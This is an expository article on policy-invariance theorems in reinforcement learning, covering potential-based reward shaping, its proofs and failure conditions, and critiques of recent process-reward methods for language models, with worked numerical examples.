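# Policy-invariance theorems as a test for changes to the training signal in reinforcement learning

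## What a learning aid is and what it means to leave the objective unchanged

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns to make a series of decisions without being given the right answer for each situation. The agent tries actions and receives numerical rewards, and an algorithm adjusts its behaviour to increase those rewards. Engineers have used the method for board games, robot arms and, more recently, the later stages of training large language models.

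Learning from the plain reward is often slow or unstable, so engineers add rewards for partial progress, reuse data from older versions of the agent, score a failed attempt as if its goal had been something easier, or rescale rewards and cap the large ones. A *learning aid* is any such change to the rewards, data, goals or update rule that is meant to speed or stabilise learning without changing the task.

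The agent may become good at the altered problem but stay bad at the original one. Policy-invariance theorems rule this out, in various precise senses. The best known, which Ng, Harada and Russell proved in 1999, covers extra rewards computed as differences in a "potential" that the designer assigns to each state. Other theorems cover other aids, and their guarantees differ considerably.

### The vocabulary, on an example with three states

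The standard model of the agent's problem is the Markov decision process (MDP). It consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a probability for each next state given the current state and action, a distribution over starting states, a reward for each transition, and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1. "Markov" refers to the assumption that the next state depends only on the current state and action.

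*Policy-Invariant Reward Shaping from LLM Feedback* (Hounwanou, Eze and Gaba, 2026) uses a three-state MDP small enough to solve by hand. The agent starts in s₀, and the action "forward" moves it to s₁ and then to s₂, where the episode ends. The action "stay" gives a reward of −0.1 and puts the agent in s₀, even from s₁. Moving from s₀ to s₁ gives a reward of 0, and moving from s₁ to s₂ gives a reward of 1. The discount factor is 0.9.

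A *policy* gives the probability of each action in each state. The *return* of an attempt is the sum of its rewards, each multiplied by γ once for every step of delay: r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + … This discounting keeps the sum finite when an attempt never ends, and it favours reaching a reward sooner. In *Reinforcement Learning*, Murphy (2025) gives the example of a reward of 1 with γ = 0.99, which is worth 0.86 to an agent that takes 15 steps to reach it and 0.84 to one that takes 17. In the three-state example, going forward twice earns a return of 0 + 0.9 × 1 = 0.9.

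The *value function* V(s) is the expected return from state s under a given policy. The *Q-function* Q(s, a) is the expected return from taking action a in s first and following the policy afterwards. Their difference, Q(s, a) − V(s), is the *advantage* of the action. For the policy that always goes forward, V(s₀) is 0.9. Staying once in s₀ and then going forward earns −0.1 + 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.71, so the advantage of "stay" there is −0.19. (Methods for language models often put a different baseline in the place of V, such as the average score of several answers to the same prompt.)

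The *original objective*, J, is the expected return under the reward and task distribution the designer started with. A policy is *optimal* if no other policy has a higher J, and the *policy order* ranks all policies by J. The table shows the return from s₀ for each policy that always chooses the same action in a given state, first under the original rewards and then under two changes to them.

| Policy | Original rewards | Bonus of 0.2 for every "stay" | Charge of 0.5 for "stay" in s₁ |
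| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Forward in s₀, forward in s₁ | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Forward in s₀, stay in s₁ | −0.47 | 0.47 | −2.84 |
| Stay in s₀ | −1.00 | 1.00 | −1.00 |

The bonus is small compared with the reward of 1, but the agent can collect it forever, so it becomes optimal never to leave s₀. The penalty doesn't change which policy is best, but it reverses the ranking of the two bad ones.

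### Why designers alter the signal, and where

The oldest reason for adding a learning aid is sparse reward. A robot that is rewarded only after it has reached for an object, grasped it and put it in the right place will at first receive no reward. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (Bahrpeyma, 2026) lists delayed and coarse rewards as further obstacles, because even when a reward arrives, it may be unclear which decision led to it.

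Data also take a long time to generate, because training a language model this way requires long answers, and everything else has to wait for the slowest ones. *Architecture-Aware Reinforcement Learning Makes Sliding-Window Attention Competitive in Math Reasoning* (2026) describes a common remedy, which is to also train on answers from recent earlier versions of the model.

Noise is another problem. The algorithm estimates each adjustment from a limited sample, and a run of bad estimates can wreck the model. In one set of experiments in *Architecture-Aware Reinforcement Learning Makes Sliding-Window Attention Competitive in Math Reasoning*, training without the extra stabilisers diverged at step 400 and ended at 60.3 per cent accuracy. With normalised advantages, it stayed stable until step 1800 and reached 63.5 per cent. Results like these explain why engineers adopt such aids without waiting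 for a theorem, but they do not show whether the aid also moved the optimum.

An aid can act in four places, and the three-state example has room for all of them.

- **The reward.** The designer adds or changes payments, as in the last two columns of the table.
- **The source of the data.** The algorithm improves one policy (the target policy) using attempts that another policy (the behaviour policy) produced, for instance last week's version of the agent.
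- **The goal label.** Suppose the task comes with a stated goal, and the reward is 1 exactly when the agent reaches it. An attempt that aimed for s₂ and got only as far as s₁ is a failure, but the designer can store it as a successful attempt at "reach s₁", which is the idea of hindsight replay.
- **The update rule.** Rewards and data stay as they were, and the designer changes the arithmetic that turns them into an adjustment of the policy.

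*Part I* (2025), a study of training techniques for language-model reasoning, reports that engineers apply clipping, which cuts off values beyond a limit, to rewards, to advantages and to the ratios that correct for old data. It matters where a technique is applied, because a proof for one place does not carry over to another. Bahrpeyma sorts methods by whether they add to the task reward, replace it, redistribute or relabel it, or leave it alone and act elsewhere. In this classification, the shaping theorems apply directly only to methods that add to the reward, so anyone who replaces or relabels it needs a separate proof.

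### Four levels of invariance

"The aid leaves the objective unchanged" can mean at least four things.

1. **Same optimal policies:** the policies that are best with the aid are exactly those that are best without it.
2. **Same policy order:** any two policies rank the same way with the aid as without it.
3. **Same expected update, or same fixed point:** the average adjustment is the same at every parameter setting or, more weakly, it is zero at the same settings.
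4. **Same learned policy:** real training, with its finite data and imperfect algorithms, ends in the same policy.

The penalty of 0.5 in the table meets the first level but not the second. If an algorithm reliably finds the best policy, the ranking of the others doesn't matter. But many algorithms stop short of the best policy, and then the ranking of the others determines which policy the designer gets. For this reason, Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2023) suggest in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* that preserving the entire order may be prudent.

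For changes to the reward, the second level can be characterised exactly. Two reward functions in the same environment order policies identically if and only if they differ by some combination of potential shaping, multiplication by a positive constant, and redistribution of reward among an action's possible next states that keeps the average the same. *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024) takes this result from earlier work. Shaping shifts J by the same amount for every policy, scaling multiplies it by the constant, and redistribution leaves it unchanged.

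The gap between the first two levels also depends on how much the designer knows in advance about the original reward. The penalty for retreating from s₁ was harmless because retreating was already a bad choice. If the original reward for that retreat had been +0.4, shuttling between s₀ and s₁ would have been the best policy, with a return of 1.89, and the same penalty would have lowered that return to −0.47. Jenner, van Hoof and Gleave (2022) prove in *Calculus on MDPs* that potential shaping is the only additive reward that is safe whatever the original reward is, provided the environment might let the agent choose between any two states that can follow the current one. Potential shaping also preserves the order, so the first two levels coincide when the additive reward must be safe for every original reward.

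The third level concerns the algorithm rather than the problem. Algorithms adjust a policy in small steps, each computed from a random sample, and an update is *unbiased* if its average over samples equals the exact update for the stated objective. Suppose the designer wants to evaluate a policy that always goes forward, using attempts by a policy that goes forward only one time in ten. Only one attempt in a hundred will have two forward moves in a row. If the designer gives that attempt a weight of 100 and all the others a weight of 0, the average is 0.01 × 100 × 0.9 = 0.9, which is the correct value. But with only fifty attempts, all of them will most likely count as zero, so an estimate can be correct on average and still be nearly useless in practice.

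The weaker half of the third level concerns only where learning comes to rest. Halving every step, for example, changes the expected update almost everywhere but does not move the resting points. If an algorithm has several resting points, a change can preserve all of them and still affect which one the algorithm reaches.

The classic theorems apply at different levels, and none proves the fourth. Ng, Harada and Russell stated theirs for the set of optimal policies. Their argument also shows that shaping preserves the order of all policies by value, because it shifts every policy's value by the same amount, as *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) explains. The basic result on importance weighting, the kind of correction used in the example with the weight of 100, belongs to the third level.

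An experiment in *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (Müller and Kudenko, 2025) shows that the second and fourth levels can differ greatly. The agent had to cross a 25-by-25 grid from one corner to the other, with no reward except at the goal. The potential was the optimal value function itself, which should be the best guidance available. The policy order was the same in every run, but learning speed depended on the agent's initial Q-values. When these were all 1 or all −1, the agent had not converged after 100,000 training steps. With initial values of 0, it converged quickly but took a long time to settle, and initial values of 0.01 removed that delay.

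An aid can also leave the objective unchanged but have no effect on learning. *Confounding Robust Continuous Control via Automatic Reward Shaping* (2026) gives this as a reason for avoiding PPO, a widely used policy-gradient algorithm, because PPO commonly sums rewards over many steps and the intermediate shaping terms cancel before they can affect learning.

It would be odd to want the fourth level literally, because designers add an aid to get a different, better policy out of the same budget. They hope that this policy is also good by the original objective, and a proof about the optimum is only part of the evidence for that. Hounwanou and colleagues prove that their aid does not change the optimum, but leave whether it speeds learning to later experiments.

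### The general form of an invariance claim

Every claim examined in the following sections has the form *for all environments in class C, aid X preserves property P of objective J.* The definition used by Jenner and colleagues is a good example. They call an added reward optimality-preserving if adding it leaves the set of optimal policies unchanged for every original reward and in every MDP compatible with a given map of allowed transitions. This definition makes the class, aid, property and objective explicit, and a claim can fail on any of the four.

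**The class C.** The simplest proof of the shaping theorem assumes that episodes never end. When an episode does end, a term remains that depends on the state where it stopped, and *PlatoLTL* (2026), a paper on training agents to follow instructions in formal logic, notes that this term would bias the optimal policy. Designers can prevent this by setting the potential to zero at the end of each episode. Changing the environment causes a more serious problem. Skalse and colleagues consider rewards that are interchangeable under one set of transition probabilities, as in the third operation above. If those probabilities change, for example in moving from a simulator to the real machine, the expected rewards can take any values wherever the two environments differ.

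**The aid X.** The aid in the proof may differ from the aid in the code. *Replay Failures as Successes* (2025) describes a method that turns a language model's failed answers into successful answers to modified instructions. Its theoretical analysis leaves out the clipping used in training, on the ground that clipping is mainly a practical stabiliser, and ignores small differences in advantage among the tokens (word fragments) of an answer. Both simplifications may well be reasonable, but the conclusion holds for the simplified method, and extending it to the method used in training requires a separate argument.

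**The property P.** Readers easily mistake a low level for a high one. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) states the shaping theorem correctly, but then adds that shaping "cannot introduce sub-optimal behaviors" and lists convergence 5 to 50 times faster when rewards are sparse among shaping's theoretical guarantees. The theorem supports neither claim. It concerns only which policies are optimal, so shaping can still encourage a half-trained agent to behave badly. It also doesn't guarantee faster learning, as the grid experiment shows.

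**The objective J.** Doubling every reward is harmless when the objective is the plain expected return. *Bootstrapped Reward Shaping* (2025) limits this claim to "un-regularized" Q-learning. Many algorithms also give the agent a bonus for keeping its choices random, which helps exploration, and doubling the task reward halves the relative weight of that bonus. Skalse and colleagues prove that scaling the rewards is no longer harmless for policies of this kind. In the three-state example, consider a policy that picks each action with probability proportional to exp(10 × advantage), using the advantages of the optimal policy. It goes forward in s₀ 87 per cent of the time with the original rewards and 98 per cent of the time with doubled rewards.

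## Potential-based reward shaping: the model theorem

In *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, Randløv and Alstrøm (1998) trained an agent to balance on a bicycle and ride it to a goal. At first they rewarded it for getting closer to the goal and did not penalise it for moving away. The agent learned to ride in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around the starting point, because it earned reward while approaching the goal and lost none while riding back.

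Klassen (2016), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, reduces the problem to four positions in a row, with the goal beyond the last. Each step between positions gives a reward of −1, the final step into the goal gives 100, and rewards are not discounted. If the designer adds 3 for each forward step between positions, a step forward gives 2 and a step back still gives −1. The agent therefore gains 1 each time it goes forward and back, and it can repeat this forever.

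The remedy is to assign the four positions the numbers 0, 3, 6 and 9 and to pay the agent the new number minus the old one. A step forward still earns an extra 3, but a step back now costs an extra 3, so the round trip costs 2 in total, exactly as it did originally. (The goal also gets a 9, so entering it brings nothing extra.)

| Route from the first position | Original rewards | 3 extra for each forward step | Potentials 0, 3, 6, 9 |
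| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Straight to the goal | 97 | 106 | 106 |
| One round trip first | 95 | 107 | 104 |
| 100 round trips first | −103 | 206 | −94 |

Each further detour raises the total under the plain bonus, whereas the potentials add 9 to every route's original total, regardless of detours. That 9 is the goal's potential minus the first position's.

### The theorem and two proofs

The general version is due to Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*. Let Φ be a potential function, which gives each state a number, and let the designer add to the original reward

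F(s, a, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

whenever action a takes the agent from s to s′. Then every policy that is optimal with the added reward is optimal without it, and vice versa. The designer needs to know nothing about the transition probabilities or the original reward, and Φ may be a bad guess about which states are good.

The shortest proof adds up the shaping rewards along one attempt. For the first three steps, with their discounts, the sum is

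(γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)) + γ(γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)) + γ²(γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)) = γ³Φ(s₃) − Φ(s₀).

In the discounted sum of shaping rewards, each intermediate potential is added once and subtracted once, so after T steps only γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀) remains. If the episode never ends, γ < 1, and Φ is bounded, the first term shrinks to zero and the total is −Φ(s₀). The agent doesn't choose where it starts, so shaping changes the return of every policy by the same amount.

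Bahrpeyma points out that a loop can earn shaping reward, contrary to how people sometimes summarise this result. If a state has potential −10 and γ = 0.9, an agent that stays there collects 0.9 × (−10) + 10 = 1 in shaping reward at every step, which looks just like the bug in the bicycle experiment. But the discounted total of staying for ever is 10, and an agent that leaves at once also collects 10 in the long run, so looping gains nothing.

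A second proof, which Klassen's slides set out, works with values instead of trajectories. The optimal Q-function satisfies the Bellman equation, which states that the value of an action is its expected reward plus the discounted value of acting optimally afterwards:

Q\*(s, a) = E[R(s, a, s′) + γ max Q\*(s′, a′)],

where the maximum is over the next action a′. Subtract Φ(s) from both sides, then add and subtract γΦ(s′) inside the expectation:

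Q\*(s, a) − Φ(s) = E[R(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) + γ max (Q\*(s′, a′) − Φ(s′))].

Φ(s′) can move inside the maximum because it doesn't depend on a′. The result is the Bellman equation for the shaped problem, with Q\* − Φ in place of the Q-function. In the discounted case that equation has only one bounded solution, so Q\* − Φ must be the shaped problem's optimal Q-function. Φ(s) is the same for every action in state s, so subtracting it doesn't change which action is best.

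### What happens to values, advantages and the policy order

The same shift holds for every policy, good or bad. Writing a prime for quantities in the shaped problem, Skalse and colleagues list the consequences:

- Q′(s, a) = Q(s, a) − Φ(s)
- V′(s) = V(s) − Φ(s)
- Q′(s, a) − V′(s) = Q(s, a) − V(s), so the advantages do not change at all
- J′ = J − E[Φ(s₀)], where the average runs over the starting states

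In the last line, shaping shifts every policy's return by the same constant, which leaves the order of the policies unchanged. This requires only that all policies have the same distribution of starting states. The gaps between policies also stay the same, so a policy within 0.05 of the best shaped return is within 0.05 of the best original return.

We can check the theorem on the three-state example from the previous section. Let Φ be 0.2 in s₀, 0.5 in s₁ and 0 in s₂, where the episode ends. The shaped reward for going forward is 0 + 0.9 × 0.5 − 0.2 = 0.25 from s₀ and 1 − 0.5 = 0.5 from s₁. The return of the policy that always goes forward is therefore 0.25 + 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.70, down from 0.90. The return of the policy that retreats from s₁ falls from −0.47 to −0.67, and that of the policy that never leaves s₀ falls from −1.00 to −1.20. The advantage of staying once in s₀ is still −0.19.

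When the objective includes a bonus for random choices, doubling the reward can change the optimal policy. Skalse and colleagues show that shaping does not, because it also shifts the corresponding "soft" Q-function by −Φ(s).

The identity also helps in choosing a potential. If Φ equals the optimal value function, the shaped optimal value is zero in every state, and the best action is the one with the highest expected immediate shaped reward. Designers rarely know this function, but they can try to approximate it. For tabular Q-learning, Wiewiora (2011) proves that shaping produces the same updates as starting the Q-values at Φ, so a potential works much like an initial guess of the values.

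### Why only potentials are safe everywhere

Ng and colleagues also proved a converse. If an added reward F is not a difference of potentials, then for some transition probabilities and some original reward, the best policy with F is not the best policy without it. An adversary may choose these transition probabilities and this original reward after seeing F.

Jenner and colleagues explain why this is true. Suppose that, from any state s, the discounted total of F is the same for every possible future, and call it G(s). Separating out the first step gives G(s) = F(s, a, s′) + γG(s′), and setting Φ = −G gives F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s). So if F is not a difference of potentials, some state must have two possible futures with different totals.

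Suppose the total F of the two futures differs by 1. In the simplest case, the adversary builds an environment where the agent must choose between these two futures, and sets the original reward so that the future with less F is better by 0.5. Adding F then makes the other future better by 0.5.

This also gives designers a test they can run by hand. The discounted sum of F must be the same along any two routes that have the same length, start and end. Suppose an agent on a grid gets a bonus of 1 for every step to the right. Going right and then up earns 1, but going up and then right earns only γ, so the bonus is not a difference of potentials, even though it seems to reward only progress. Jenner and colleagues prove that checking pairs of two-step routes like these is enough, as long as any two steps out of a state can be followed by steps to a common state.

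The original converse assumes a designer who knows nothing about the transitions, so the adversary may let an agent jump from any state to any other. A designer may know more than this. On a grid, for example, the designer knows that the agent cannot teleport and may be unsure only about the position of the walls. The stronger result of Jenner and colleagues, described in the previous section, shows that even with such partial knowledge, bounded potentials are still the only safe choice in many cases.

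### Why other bonuses can still be harmless

Some bonuses that are not differences of potentials are still harmless. For example, adding a second copy of the original reward R only doubles the reward, so the best policies stay the same in every environment, even though R is generally not a difference of potentials. This bonus fails the converse because the converse also covers other original rewards. If the original reward had been −½R, adding R would have turned it into +½R and reversed every preference. That possibility is irrelevant to a designer who knows that the reward is R.

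Skalse and colleagues settle the question for a single environment with known transition probabilities. A new reward R₂ has the same set of optimal policies as the original reward R₁ if and only if there is a function Ψ that gives each state a number such that, for every state s and action a,

E[R₂(s, a, s′) + γΨ(s′)] ≤ Ψ(s),

with equality exactly when a is an optimal action in s under R₁.

The left-hand side is the value of taking a if later states are worth Ψ. The condition therefore makes Ψ the new optimal value function, with the two sides equal for the originally optimal actions and the left-hand side smaller for all others. To build such a reward, the designer can pick any values for Ψ (zero where the episode ends), give each originally optimal action the expected reward that makes the two sides equal, and give every other action less than the expected reward that would make them equal.

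This class is much wider than potential shaping. Shaping corresponds to Ψ = V\* − Φ and leaves every shortfall unchanged, because the shortfalls are the advantages. The general condition lets each shortfall take any positive size. In the three-state example, retreating from s₁ falls short of going forward by 1 − 0.71 = 0.29. The penalty of 0.5 in the previous section raised this to 0.79, so the best policy did not change. A *bonus* for retreating would not have changed it either, as long as the bonus stayed below 0.29. With a larger bonus, the agent would do best to shuttle between s₀ and s₁ forever.

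The condition that allows this extra freedom refers to the optimal actions of the original problem, and a designer who already knows those actions hardly needs a learning aid. Potential-based shaping does not require this knowledge, which is the main reason the narrower theorem is more useful in practice.

*Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping* (Forbes, Wang and colleagues, 2025) proves that every non-trivial environment has bonuses that preserve the optimal policies but are not potential-based. Its method, ADOPS, starts from an arbitrary bonus and corrects it only where it would make a suboptimal action look at least as good as the best one, or an optimal action look worse than another. The ideal version uses the exact optimal values, but the working version uses the agent's current estimates of them, so its corrections can be wrong while those estimates are poor.

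### The conditions

The telescoping proof works only if the leftover term γᵀΦ(s_T) vanishes, or is at least the same for every policy.

With finitely many states and endless episodes, this always holds, because a finite set of potentials is bounded. With infinitely many states, it can fail. For example, in a corridor with positions 0, 1, 2 and so on, the potential Φ(n) = γ⁻ⁿ grows without limit. An agent that starts at 0 and always moves right collects a shaping reward of γ × γ⁻⁽ⁿ⁺¹⁾ − γ⁻ⁿ = 0 at each step. An agent that stays at 0 collects γ − 1 at each step, for a discounted total of −1. The shaping therefore favours moving right over staying by 1, whatever the task is.

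The discount in F also has to match the one in the agent's objective. A common mistake is to use Φ(s′) − Φ(s) when the agent discounts at γ. The middle terms then no longer cancel, and the agent receives an extra (1 − γ)Φ(s′), discounted, on every step that takes it to s′, which is a small reward for being in states with high potential. In the three-state example, let Φ be 3 in s₀ and s₁ and 0 in s₂. Without the γ, going forward twice returns 0.9 × (1 − 3) = −1.8 and staying in s₀ forever returns −1, so the agent should never finish. With the γ, the two returns are −2.1 and −4, each 3 less than the original returns of 0.9 and −1.

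Terminal states cause the most trouble. *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning* (Grześ, 2017) gives an example with two of them. The first has a reward of 0 and a potential of 1000, and the second has a reward of 100 and a potential of 10. From a starting state with potential 0, the shaped reward is 1000γ for reaching the first and 100 + 10γ for reaching the second. The agent therefore prefers the first, despite its lower original reward, whenever γ exceeds 10/99, or about 0.1, which includes practically every discount factor in use.

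Grześ had earlier proposed to give no shaping reward on the last step, but this only moves the problem to the states just before the end. Setting the potential to zero wherever an attempt stops, as described in the previous section, solves it. The last step then subtracts whatever shaping reward the agent had gained by reaching a high potential. The same rule applies to time limits, because an attempt cut off after 1,000 steps would otherwise leave a term for the final state's potential in the return. A state where one attempt stops may keep its ordinary potential in other attempts that pass through it.

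The goal in Klassen's bicycle has a potential of 9, which seems to break this rule, but it does no harm because there is only one goal and no discounting, so every route that arrives has the same leftover of 9. Subtracting 9 from all five potentials would leave the rewards unchanged and give the goal a potential of zero. With discounting, the leftover becomes 9γᵀ, which is larger for shorter routes, so the agent has an artificial reason to hurry even when there is only one goal.

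The undiscounted theorem also assumes that every policy eventually reaches the absorbing end state with probability 1. Without this assumption, the returns may not be finite.

### Potentials that change over time or depend on the action

Designers often want to revise the potential during training, for instance because the agent has learned more about which states are valuable. Devlin and Kudenko showed in 2012 that the theorem survives if the reward for a step at time t is

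γΦₜ₊₁(s′) − Φₜ(s).

The potential used when arriving at a state must equal the one subtracted when leaving it at the next step. The middle terms then cancel as before and leave −Φ₀(s₀).

Bahrpeyma describes how easily software can violate this pairing. Many algorithms store past steps and reuse them later. If the program keeps the old value of Φ(s) but recomputes Φ(s′) with a newer potential, the terms no longer cancel and the proof does not apply. Recomputing both with the current potential is better, because each reused step then has the same form as shaping with a fixed potential. But the agent is still trained on a series of slightly different shaped problems, and the theorem doesn't show whether learning converges.

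A potential may also depend on information such as the agent's own value estimates. Bahrpeyma warns that the guarantee then holds for a larger process whose state includes those estimates, and does not automatically carry over to the original environment.

Wiewiora, Cottrell and Elkan had already extended shaping in 2003 to potentials that depend on the action as well as the state. Such potentials suit advice like "brake here". The added reward is γΦ(s′, a′) − Φ(s, a), where a′ is the next action, and the Q-values shift by −Φ(s, a). This shift can change which action has the highest Q-value. Suppose two actions are worth 5 and 4, and the advice gives them potentials of 3 and 0. The shaped values are 2 and 4, so an agent that picks the larger one chooses the wrong action. The agent has to add Φ(s, a) back before comparing the actions, which restores 5 and 4. Policy invariance therefore requires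 changing how the agent selects actions as well as the reward.

### The attempt to make any bonus safe

Potentials are an awkward way to express advice. An expert may want to say that moving right is good, but the grid test above shows that such a bonus is not a difference of potentials. In *Expressing Arbitrary Reward Functions as Potential-Based Advice* (2015), Harutyunyan, Devlin and colleagues proposed translating any bonus into potentials automatically.

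The method learns a second value function Φ during training and uses it as a potential that changes over time and depends on the action. It trains Φ on the negative of the expert's bonus B, so once Φ has converged, it satisfies Φ(s, a) = −B(s, a) + γE[Φ(s′, a′)]. Rearranging gives γE[Φ(s′, a′)] − Φ(s, a) = B(s, a), so the shaping reward equals the expert's bonus on average.

Because the potential depends on the action, the agent has to add it back when choosing an action. Harutyunyan and colleagues derived that the correct term to add is the *initial* potential, Φ₀(s, a). If Φ starts at zero, there is then nothing to add, and the agent can act on its shaped Q-values directly. This would have made any bonus safe.

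That conclusion should look suspicious, because once Φ has settled, the agent is in effect learning from the original reward plus an arbitrary, uncorrected bonus. The same setup led the bicycle agent to ride in circles.

*Useful Policy Invariant Shaping from Arbitrary Advice* (Behboudian, Satsangi and colleagues, 2020), which Harutyunyan co-authored, identified the error. The formula with Φ₀ is correct only for the agent's first state and action. A Q-value for a state visited at time t is a sum that begins at time t, and telescoping that sum leaves −Φₜ(s, a), the current estimate. Starting Φ at zero doesn't make this term zero later.

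They confirmed it on a two-by-two grid with a reward of 1 at the goal, γ = 0.3, and a bad expert who gives a reward of 1 for every move away from the goal. An agent with the original method never converged to the shortest path, and more exploration did not help. This is because, from a square next to the goal, finishing yields a return of 1, but stepping away and coming back forever yields 1 + 0.09 + 0.0081 + …, or about 1.10. The earlier experiments had used only helpful advice, so they could not have revealed the problem.

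Adding the current potential Φₜ restores the invariance, and in the same grid the corrected agent found the shortest path despite the bad expert. With a good expert, however, it learned more slowly than an agent with no advice. Behboudian and colleagues attribute this to a mismatch in timing. With helpful advice, the learned potential becomes steadily more negative, so the current correction is larger than the potential that shaped the agent's Q-values earlier, and it pushes the agent away from the recommended actions.

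The replacement, policy-invariant explicit shaping (PIES), does not change the reward. The agent learns Q from the original reward and separately learns Φ from the advice. It then picks the action that maximises Q(s, a) − ξΦ(s, a). The weight ξ starts at 1 and falls in equal steps to 0 over a number of episodes that the designer chooses. PIES found the optimal policy when the expert gave bad advice. With good advice, it learned faster than the unadvised agent on a 20-by-20 grid and when balancing a pole on a cart.

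This is weaker protection than the theorem of Ng and colleagues provides. While ξ is positive, the advice can steer the agent toward any behavior. The agent ends up with the right policy because the advice eventually disappears, provided enough training remains to undo any harm. The designer also has to choose the rate of decay, which is hard without knowing how good the advice is. In the small grid, the best setting was 5 episodes for the bad expert and 50 for the good one.

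## Process rewards for language models that cite the shaping theorem

A language model may write thousands of tokens before a program checks its answer and returns a single reward, 1 for right or 0 for wrong. That reward doesn't show which part of the text helped. A *process reward* adds a score for intermediate work, such as a line of reasoning, a step in a formal proof or a call to an external tool. The model may learn to earn these scores instead of getting answers right, and several recent papers cite the shaping theorem as protection against this.

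When the theorem is applied to a language model, the state is the prompt plus everything the model has written so far, and an action appends more text. The potential of a state is the score of the unfinished text, so the process reward for a step is the score after the step minus the score before it. Responses are finite, and γ is usually 1. *Beyond Imitation* (2025) derives policy invariance for this setting, and the argument works if all complete responses have the same potential, normally zero.

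### A valid potential cancels within the group

Many of these papers use group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which samples several responses to the same prompt and scores each against the group's average. Suppose the process rewards meet the theorem's conditions and the algorithm adds them up over the whole response. The sum is then Φ(end) − Φ(prompt) = −Φ(prompt). All responses in the group share the prompt, so they all receive the same constant, and subtracting the average removes it. (GRPO usually also divides by the group's standard deviation, which a constant doesn't change either.)

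In the table, the prompt has a score of 0.4. The last column shows what happens if the complete response keeps its score instead of dropping to zero.

| Outcome reward | Score of complete response | Advantage, outcome only | Advantage, valid potential | Advantage, final score kept |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| 1 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| 0 | 0.7 | −0.5 | −0.5 | −0.3 |
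| 0 | 0.1 | −0.5 | −0.5 | −0.9 |

A valid potential has no effect when the algorithm assigns credit to whole responses. If a process reward changes what the model learns, either the algorithm assigns credit step by step or the reward breaks one of the theorem's conditions.

### What step-by-step credit can add

Suppose the algorithm credits each token with all the rewards that come after it. A valid potential then adds −Φ(s) to that credit, where s is the text before the token. This amount is the same whichever token comes next, so it acts as a baseline that can make the updates less noisy but doesn't change their average.

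*Le Critique* (2026) shows that a baseline is harmless in this sense if any information it uses beyond the preceding text is independent of the current token, given that text. Later tokens and the response's own reward fail this condition. The group average in GRPO includes the response's own reward, but this only multiplies the advantages by a constant (7/8 in a group of eight).

Even the effect on noise can disappear in PPO, which uses a critic, a second network that estimates the value of each state. *PROMPTMINER* (2025), a paper on reconstructing the prompts behind generated images, proves that if the critic's estimates shift by −Φ, every sample has the same advantage with and without shaping. A valid potential can therefore help PPO only while the critic's estimates have not fully shifted by −Φ.

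Some methods instead credit each step only with its own change in score. The theorem doesn't cover these methods because it applies to sums of rewards. If Φ is the model's true chance of succeeding from each piece of unfinished text, the change in Φ equals the step's advantage, which is the ideal credit. With any other score, the model learns to write whatever raises the score. Setting the final potential to zero doesn't prevent this, because the penalty falls entirely on the last step and mainly discourages the model from finishing.

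### Potentials that are not zero at the end

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing, Evaluating, and Optimizing Complex Reasoning*, claim a proof of invariance for a "thinking reward". They had a language model compare pairs of reasoning traces for organisation, redundancy and validity. All the traces led to correct answers. They then trained a smaller model on 103,000 of these comparisons to score new traces. During GRPO training, a wrong answer earns 0, and a right answer earns

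1 − α + αq,

where q is the trace's score, squeezed between 0 and 1, and α is 0.2. A right answer therefore earns between 0.8 and 1.

The proof treats the score of the unfinished reasoning as a potential. It sets the score of the prompt to zero, but not that of the complete response, so with γ = 1 the process rewards add up to the final score. Zhang and colleagues present this as convenient because they only need to score complete responses. But if the final potential were also set to zero, the process rewards would add up to zero.

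The theorem as stated is false. Two correct answers with q = 0.9 and q = 0.3 earn 0.98 and 0.86 under the new reward, whereas both earned 1 under the original. A policy that always gives the second answer was optimal before and no longer is. Zhang and colleagues themselves argue elsewhere that their reward helps because it distinguishes between correct answers that the original reward scores equally.

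Reducing the basic reward for a right answer to 0.8 does not repair the proof, because it lowers the reward for both answers equally. Giving the bonus only to right answers does help, because every right answer then scores higher than every wrong one. If the model could choose any response to each prompt, the best policy under the new reward would always give the highest-scoring right answer. That policy would also be optimal under the original reward, so the new optimal policies would be a subset of the old ones.

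A real model can't choose so freely, and a less accurate model can get a higher average reward under the new scheme. A model that is right 90 per cent of the time with q = 0.1 averages 0.9 × 0.82 = 0.738, while one that is right 80 per cent of the time with q = 0.9 averages 0.8 × 0.98 = 0.784. But because a right answer always earns between 0.8 and 1, the best model under the new reward must be at least 80 per cent as accurate as the most accurate model available.

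The same leftover term appears in other papers, including *PhysEDA* (2026), which applies shaping to circuit layout. There, the term depends on the final layout, so it can change which layout is best unless all final layouts have the same potential.

Hounwanou and colleagues use a language model's progress scores as potentials for a separate agent. In one check of their three-state example, they set every potential to 1 and report a shaped value of 0.71. If the final state's potential were zero, the value would be 0.90 − 1 = −0.10. The difference of 0.81 is the final state's discounted potential, γ² × 1, which they describe as vanishing. This term didn't change the best policy in that example.

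### Potentials that depend on more than the text so far

Another problem with the thinking reward is that its potential depends on the final answer. The potential is the score of the unfinished text if the final answer turns out to be right, and zero otherwise. If two responses share their first paragraph but only one reaches the right answer, that paragraph can have two different potentials. The formal proof leaves out this dependence, so it applies to a different reward from the one used in training.

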